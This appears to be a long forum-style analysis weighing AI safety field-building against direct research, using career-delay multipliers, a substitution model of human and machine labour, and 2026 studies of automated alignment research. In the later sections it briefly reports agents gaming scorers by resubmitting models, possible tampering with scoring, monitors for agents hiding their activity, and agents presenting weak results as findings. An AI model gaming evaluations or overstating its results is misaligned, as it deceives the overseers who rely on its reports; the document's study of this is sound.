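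If the average student needed one year instead of three, the student programme's multiplier with four years left would rise from 0.45 to 1.35, and the programme would beat the professional one whenever more than two years remained. With four years left, the two programmes break even if students need about 20 months on average. If a school programme's recruits need six years on average, almost none of them will be ready in four.

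But Bergal says only that the delay is short "in many cases", and the formula must also include the slow ones. An organiser of the University of Chicago's student group estimates that a first research project can save a complete beginner about a year, but that reaching a good research organisation still takes at least three years in total. This is close to Rose's estimate of two to four years, based on the 2020 survey. Programmes that start with more experienced people get results faster. Five months after the spring 2024 programme at MATS, three-quarters of the fellows in its extension had published a paper, a forum post or code. Most of those fellows had already been preparing for some time when they arrived, so their full delay was much longer than five months.

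BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 18 participants were working full-time on AI safety when the course began, and that 123, or 37% of the cohort, were doing so by the time of a survey in 2024. About a third of those who started outside the field got in within roughly two years. These participants had chosen to apply for a course on AI alignment, so they were probably closer to entering the field than a student attending their first university group event.

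BlueDot judged that 20 of the 105 newcomers would not be working on AI safety without the course, and that the course had helped the other 85 get there sooner. If it sped up each of the 85 by six months (an invented figure), it added about 42 years of work. With four years of research left, the 20 would add 80 years, so speeding people up would account for about a third of the course's effect. With twenty years left, the 20 would add 400 years, and that share would fall to about a tenth. Short timelines therefore make it more worthwhile to help people who are already heading into the field.

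Delays also vary between students, which the average doesn't show. Suppose half of a programme's students need one year and half need five. The average delay is still three years, but with four years left, the faster students each do three years of research and the slower ones do none. That averages 1.5 years per student, compared with one year if every student needed three. A programme that can identify the faster students in advance can raise the average further by selecting them.

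The guide for organisers favours graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute meaningfully within two to three years. It would steer technical students who need longer towards governance, where there is less existing work to learn. It also warns organisers who do useful research not to give it up for more organising, since the most successful people to come out of university groups have often been the organisers. A reply argued that the guide overrated graduate students, because people with little experience have often done some of the best work, and undergraduates will often look more promising over a two-year window. Its author welcomed the point, since undergraduates are easier to involve. Neither gave figures, but a doctoral student with three years of a thesis left may well be less free to change subject than an undergraduate who can take a semester off.

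### How long professionals take

A delay of six months looks optimistic for professionals. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says that exceptionally talented people from other quantitative fields have moved into AI safety, sometimes in less than a year. Those are some of the fastest moves by some of the most able people.

The interviews mentioned earlier with 18 experienced professionals give a bleaker picture. Thirteen of them, with an average of 15 years' experience, called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had ever made. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on courses, conferences and applications. One senior candidate went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven eventually felt they couldn't justify spending more time, and five focused on their own projects.

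Some obstacles had little to do with ability. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that tested whether candidates knew the community, such as which events they had attended. Nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. A professional from public health said she had repeatedly heard that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety, although her own work had mostly involved making quick decisions with too little information.

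The interviewers found most of these professionals through an article about the difficulty of getting hired, and did not separate those who had succeeded from those still trying. People who moved quickly had less reason to take part. We therefore can't estimate the average delay from these interviews, but they make an assumed delay of six months hard to defend. If professionals need 18 months, their multiplier with four years left falls from 1.05 to 0.75, so the recruiter would do better to stay in research. The student programme would then overtake the professional one at six years left instead of eight.

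*From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* records one such move in detail. Its author was about to retire but changed his mind because he was worried about threats to humanity's survival. He logged 136 one-to-one conversations, 100 podcasts, 12 papers and 21 job applications. Applications took 11% of his hours, and contract work and a role he had created took 21%. He spent much of the rest learning about the field and meeting people in it, which a well-designed programme might shorten.

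Commenters on a later post, *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, disagreed about whether he should have tried. One thought the movement had too few people with long leadership experience. Another thought he would do more good by staying in his old career and donating than by searching for a job. A professional who could donate $100,000 a year would cover half the cost of a $200,000 researcher. Donating would be the better choice if he would do less than half a researcher's work himself, provided his donation funds someone who would otherwise go unfunded. Students usually have much less to donate.

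### Making the move shorter

Bergal would like to see projects for both students and experienced professionals in 2026. Her list includes programmes about AI risk for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area and retreats where promising students meet people who work in the field.

BlueDot Impact offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people to leave their jobs and move into the field. Suppose a professional receives $100,000, has a 30% chance of being someone who would not have entered the field otherwise, and starts useful work after six months. With four years left, each added year of research costs the donor about $95,000, excluding the professional's later salary. Suppose a student place costs $30,000, with the same assumptions about students as before. Each added year, measured in the recruiter's own research, then costs $200,000. With ten years left, the costs are about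 $35,000 for the professional and $29,000 for the student. The number of years left can therefore change which option is better for money as well as for time.

Employers could also reduce the delay. One interviewee suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former American government programme that gave graduates of any subject a single assessment. Those who passed could apply to every federal agency and then had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has no single employer to run such a programme, but several organisations could agree to accept the same test. The eight-month candidate would then have had to prove their basic competence only once.

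The training that employers recommend is short. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports the advice of 38 leaders of organisations working to make advanced AI go well. They most often recommended BlueDot's courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship, MATS and several other fellowships, none of which takes as long as a degree. For professionals, the gap between finishing a course and getting a job may be longer than the course itself.

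### Seniority or speed

The labels "student" and "professional" are only rough guides to how soon someone will be useful. MATS admits exceptional undergraduates, doctoral students and people leaving industry or policy jobs to the same fellowship. Its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications in three rounds with their mentors' later ratings. No feature, including level of education, was a consistently strong predictor, and together the features explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the round. A doctorate therefore seems to be a poor guide to which admitted fellows will do well. Education may still matter among applicants as a whole, because the analysis included only 55 to 67 fellows per round, all of whom had passed a competitive selection.

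How quickly a recruit becomes useful matters more when less time is left. If a recruit needs three years before doing useful work and four years are left, starting a year sooner doubles his contribution from one year of research to two, which is as valuable as doubling his ability. With twenty years left, starting a year sooner adds only 6%, so a programme should be willing to wait an extra year for someone 10% better.

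Experienced professionals can still add a lot where the field lacks supervisors. In an earlier example, a researcher with three juniors to supervise was worth 2.5 researchers. If the professional programme recruited just one such person, its multiplier with four years left would be about 2.6. But that person would have to know enough about AI safety to choose good projects for the juniors, and someone who has managed software engineers for 15 years may not. If they needed two years to learn it, the multiplier would fall to 1.5, only slightly above the 1.35 for students who are ready in one year.

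## What automated research does to the value of new researchers

The multiplier formula treats human research as fully useful until some date and worthless afterwards. AI is more likely to take over research gradually, and it may be able to do the work a newcomer is training to do years before it can replace her mentors.

In a March 2026 comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a reader guessed that perhaps half of those who start studying or working on AI safety over the following year would be below "intelligence escape velocity", meaning that AI would improve at research faster than they do and they would never catch up. The reader would therefore already put less effort into the early stages of recruitment.

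Field-building can still beat direct research if half the recruits never do useful research. With ten years left, the student programme in the earlier examples had a multiplier of 3.15, and losing half its recruits would lower that to about 1.6, which still favours recruiting. The reader's forecast that AI will outperform top human experts in 2028 weakens the case for field-building more, because students who need three years would arrive too late.

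Another commenter replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research. They thought most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what might reduce the danger, and from building tools that could help countries or companies coordinate. The first reader agreed that the argument about lagging behind AI applies much less to policy and communication. But if research matters so little, a researcher also gives up little by leaving it, so the commenter's reply favours field-building over direct research regardless of what AI can do.

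The commenter added that field-building attracts very able people who will use AI to improve themselves, and that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute. The reader accepted this, but expected that people with too little background in AI safety would soon only be managing AI agents, which another agent could do.

The reader also argued that newcomers who plan to do something other than research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, because researchers gain nothing from working with someone who can't contribute. The commenter asked what these newcomers would lose by this, since policymakers might still talk to them and the public might still read what they write. That is a fair question about writers, but applicants to a research fellowship do need a mentor to choose them.

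### Substitutes or complements

People may also be needed to direct AI systems that do research and to check their results. In that case, more AI could make each person more valuable. Economists have a standard formula for this. Let H be the amount of human research labour, M the amount of machine labour, and Y the research they produce together:

Y = (aH^ρ + bM^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights a and b set how much each kind of labour contributes, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one replaces the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, like two brands of petrol. When ρ is negative, neither is much use without the other, like lorries and drivers. If returns are logarithmic, as in the earlier example, the value of research is log Y and one more human is worth

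aH^(ρ−1) × Y^(−ρ)

As machine labour (M) grows, this falls if ρ is above 0 and rises if ρ is below 0. The table shows the effect of M growing from 1 to 100 when a and b are both 0.5 and H is 1. The last column applies the change to the student programme, assuming that the recruiter would otherwise do her own research while M is 1 and that her recruits start when M has reached 100.

| ρ | Value of one more human, M = 1 | Value of one more human, M = 100 | Student programme's multiplier |
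|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.15 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 6.2 |

These figures are only illustrative, but with them two people who agree about everything else can disagree by a factor of a hundred. At ρ = 0.5, recruiting students stops being better than research once machine labour has grown about 28-fold. Growth of that size is plausible. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, The Decoder reports, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more while humans still set the direction.

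The result also depends on the logarithm. If every unit of research were equally valuable regardless of how much had been done, one more human at ρ = 0.5 would add 2.75 units when M is 100, up from 0.5 when M is 1. Someone who thinks safety research has barely reached diminishing returns should worry less that automation will reduce the value of new researchers.

If humans and machines are substitutes, how soon a recruit can start useful work matters a great deal. Suppose ρ is 0.5, machine labour quadruples every year, and ten years are left. A recruit who needs three years before doing useful work will contribute the equivalent of four months of research today, while one who needs only a year will contribute the equivalent of 14 months. If machine labour did not grow, the first would contribute seven years of research and the second nine.

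### What agents can do when research has a score

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for human and machine researchers in AI safety, but several results from 2026 bear on it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten common faults in language models, such as deceiving users or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on several tests. The agents could see each other's scores and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

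For comparison, 28 researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults. They had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. Each spent up to eight hours on an idea, which the team then implemented and scored the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults after an average of 6.4 hours.

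The contest was uneven, as the paper acknowledges. Only the agents, not the researchers, could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead is luck.

Another part of the experiment is more informative about ρ. The team started 30 new runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so human direction added nothing that the team could detect on this kind of task. However, all the agents had read the same survey of human research.

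The agents were also cheaper, at about $4 an hour each compared with the $150 an hour paid to researchers. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding the computing power for training the models, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

In another test, the team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The task is close to the work a company's safety team does, but the audit covered only those ten faults.

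### The same model on an open question

Most important research questions have no ready-made score for judging an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

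The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

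GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, made nearly all the same mistakes when the team gave it one of the two questions. But the test covered only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The team plans to test newer models, which could do better.

Both experiments relied mainly on the same model, so the difference between their results probably comes from the task. Agents seem to be close substitutes for a researcher with a few years' experience when a test can measure success. When the task required deciding what would count as an answer, they did the labour but lacked the judgement. Chen and colleagues suggest having humans build the tests, agents search for methods, and humans refine what the agents find.

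### What the AI companies report

AI companies have published figures on their own use of AI in research, but none of these isolates safety research. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a human supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did large parts under close direction or played a greater role, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic relied on AI for the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in this.

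OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar mixture. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 days for every day worked by a human in its research organisation. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

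OpenAI expects the tasks that AI does worst to become the new bottlenecks. Anthropic has already run into one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*: Claude writes code so quickly that human review now holds work back. If review takes a tenth of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project becomes ten times faster and can't get any faster unless review does. This points to a negative ρ, at least for people who can review the code.

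*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also considers this kind of bottleneck. If AI can do only some parts of research, perhaps because it lacks taste, a shortage of human labour could slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues also expect spurts of growth, in which AI improves the parts of its own design that are easy to check until the other parts limit further progress.

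Their model also gives a rough idea of whether machine labour is about to grow explosively. They estimate that AI progress would speed itself up, without more people or chips, if each extra point on a common index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been around 9% a point, which is well short of the threshold but rising. The 9% estimate relies partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in one survey reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while a survey at Anthropic gave a figure of about four.

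### When the human part shrinks

Even if humans and machines complement each other now, AI may learn to do the tasks that still need a human. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this possibility by treating research as many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can do. As AI improves, the share that only humans can do shrinks.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all tasks are equally important, ρ is −1 and machine labour is 100. Humans divide their time among the tasks that only they can do, and machines do the rest. If half of the tasks need a human, one more human is worth 0.99. If only one in twenty does, one more is worth 0.22, which is less than the 0.5 when half of the tasks needed a human and there was little machine labour. A field-builder therefore has to consider how long tasks will keep needing humans, as well as how valuable human work is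 today.

One of Anthropic's tests suggests that people's advantage over AI in research judgement is already shrinking. The company compared the next step a person chose in a research session with the step AI would have taken. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is a kind of judgement, though a smaller one than choosing the question, which the agents on the two unpublished papers did badly.

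Checking may not need many people either. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents at work at any time on its most-used internal platform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that automatic systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases. Chen and colleagues also used AI monitors, which caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance.

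These numbers don't show what the monitors missed. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and more determined ones might tamper with the scoring. They also cite a paper by Aleksandr Bowkis and others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research is dangerous where human judgement is too flawed to catch its errors. The field may need only a few people to check AI research, but they would have to be very good at it.

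### Beginners and their mentors

This is a problem for newcomers, because judgement usually comes with experience and much of a beginner's work is execution. Suppose experienced people direct the research by choosing and judging projects, while beginners and machines execute it and are interchangeable. Suppose also that direction and execution are complements, with ρ = −1. If the labour available for execution rises from 1 to 100, the value of one more experienced person rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and the value of one more beginner falls from 0.5 to 0.0001.

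The real contrast is surely less extreme, but AI can already do some typical beginners' tasks, such as rerunning a published paper's analysis from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded at this about 20% of the time on a standard test in 2024, and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

So the first reader's worry about the early stages of recruitment can be right even if automation makes experienced researchers more valuable. An introductory course would then be worth running only if enough of its students developed good judgement before AI did. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That target may slip, but a programme whose recruits need three years depends on it slipping, or on people still having plenty to do afterwards.

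AI could help beginners by saving their supervisors' time. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at solving such problems, and one team stopped holding office hours. But a supervisor who can run agents for a few dollars an hour has less reason to take on a beginner.

In the earlier example of 20 supervisors with three juniors each, the juniors did 54 units of research. If AI saves each supervisor enough time to take a fourth junior, the juniors do about 69 units. If each supervisor instead replaces one junior with agents, the remaining juniors do about 37. A fellowship can make the first outcome more likely by offering mentors something besides the fellows' work, such as money or help with management.

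Some newcomers will do work that agents can't. Chen Yueh-Han, a trainee in Anthropic's fellowship programme, was first author on the experiment on ten faults and helped to design it. Agents in that experiment outdid researchers with more than two years' experience. But building the tests, hiding some from the agents and deciding what counted as cheating all required the kind of judgement that field-builders should look for.

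AI tools may help such people become useful sooner, since they no longer need to be excellent programmers to run an experiment. Someone with good judgement who codes slowly probably gains the most from agents that can do all of the engineering. Selecting applicants mainly on coding ability would exclude some of these people and admit others whose main skill is losing value.

### Automation and the researcher's own work

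A researcher deciding whether to recruit can't assume that her own work is safe from automation. The 28 people in the experiment were already in the field, and agents beat their ideas within a working day. She gives up little by leaving research for a year if AI will soon redo that year's work for a few hundred dollars.

Her contribution then depends on timing, much as it does for a recruit who would have entered the field anyway. If agents will be able to do her project in 2028, doing it in 2026 brings the result forward by two years. This may be worth very little for a small improvement to a training method, but it is worth much more for a result that companies need before they hand research over to AI.

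Chen and colleagues list several such problems. Some faults are so new or rare that nobody has built a test for them, which leaves agents with nothing to improve against. Others may appear only during work that lasts days, which makes each experiment slow. Companies also need monitors that can catch an agent trying to hide what it is doing. A researcher who can make progress on these problems now has a strong case for staying in direct research, because her recruits might arrive after companies have handed the work to agents.

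If AI agents could soon do a researcher's project, she has a much weaker case for continuing it. She could change projects or recruit people who already have good judgement. She should not spend the year training students to do the same kind of work, since agents will be more capable by the time the students start.

### Buying computing power instead

If agents cost $4 an hour, a donor might do better to pay for computing power than to train or hire anyone. A researcher who costs $200,000 a year costs about $100 an hour. The same money would run 25 agents, not counting the cost of their experiments.

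The share of the budget that should go to agents also depends on ρ. Suppose the weights are equal, as before, and a unit of machine labour costs a twenty-fifth as much as a unit of human labour. At ρ = −1, the best mix is five units of machine labour for each unit of human labour, and 83% of the money still goes to people. At ρ = 0.5, the best mix is 625 to one, and people get 4% of the money.

A donor doesn't have to settle on a value of ρ to see that some safety researchers may have too little computing power. The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. MATS gave each fellow $12,000 for computing in summer 2026, which comes to $200 per working day and may also have to cover experiments. Raising this to $600 a day would cost another $24,000 per fellow, nearly as much as the stipend and computing budget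 of one more fellow. If agents complement people, some programmes may achieve more by giving their current fellows more computing power than by admitting more fellows.

Experiments could still limit what agents achieve. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power for experiments at four AI companies. In one model, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace computing power. The other model assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and gave an elasticity of about zero. In that case, extra researchers, whether human or machine, would achieve nothing without more chips. The paper can't show which model is right, because it has only 27 yearly observations and the data involve a lot of guesswork.

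Safety researchers can avoid some of this cost when small models have the same faults as large ones. The agents' methods for fixing the ten faults still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had practised on. But researchers need access to the most capable models to study faults that appear only in them, and a donor may be unable to buy that access at any price.

AI companies own most of the relevant computing power. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety, by its own conservative estimate. Raising that to 7% would give safety researchers there about a sixth more computing power. An employee or a government official might be able to bring this about without being better at research than Claude.
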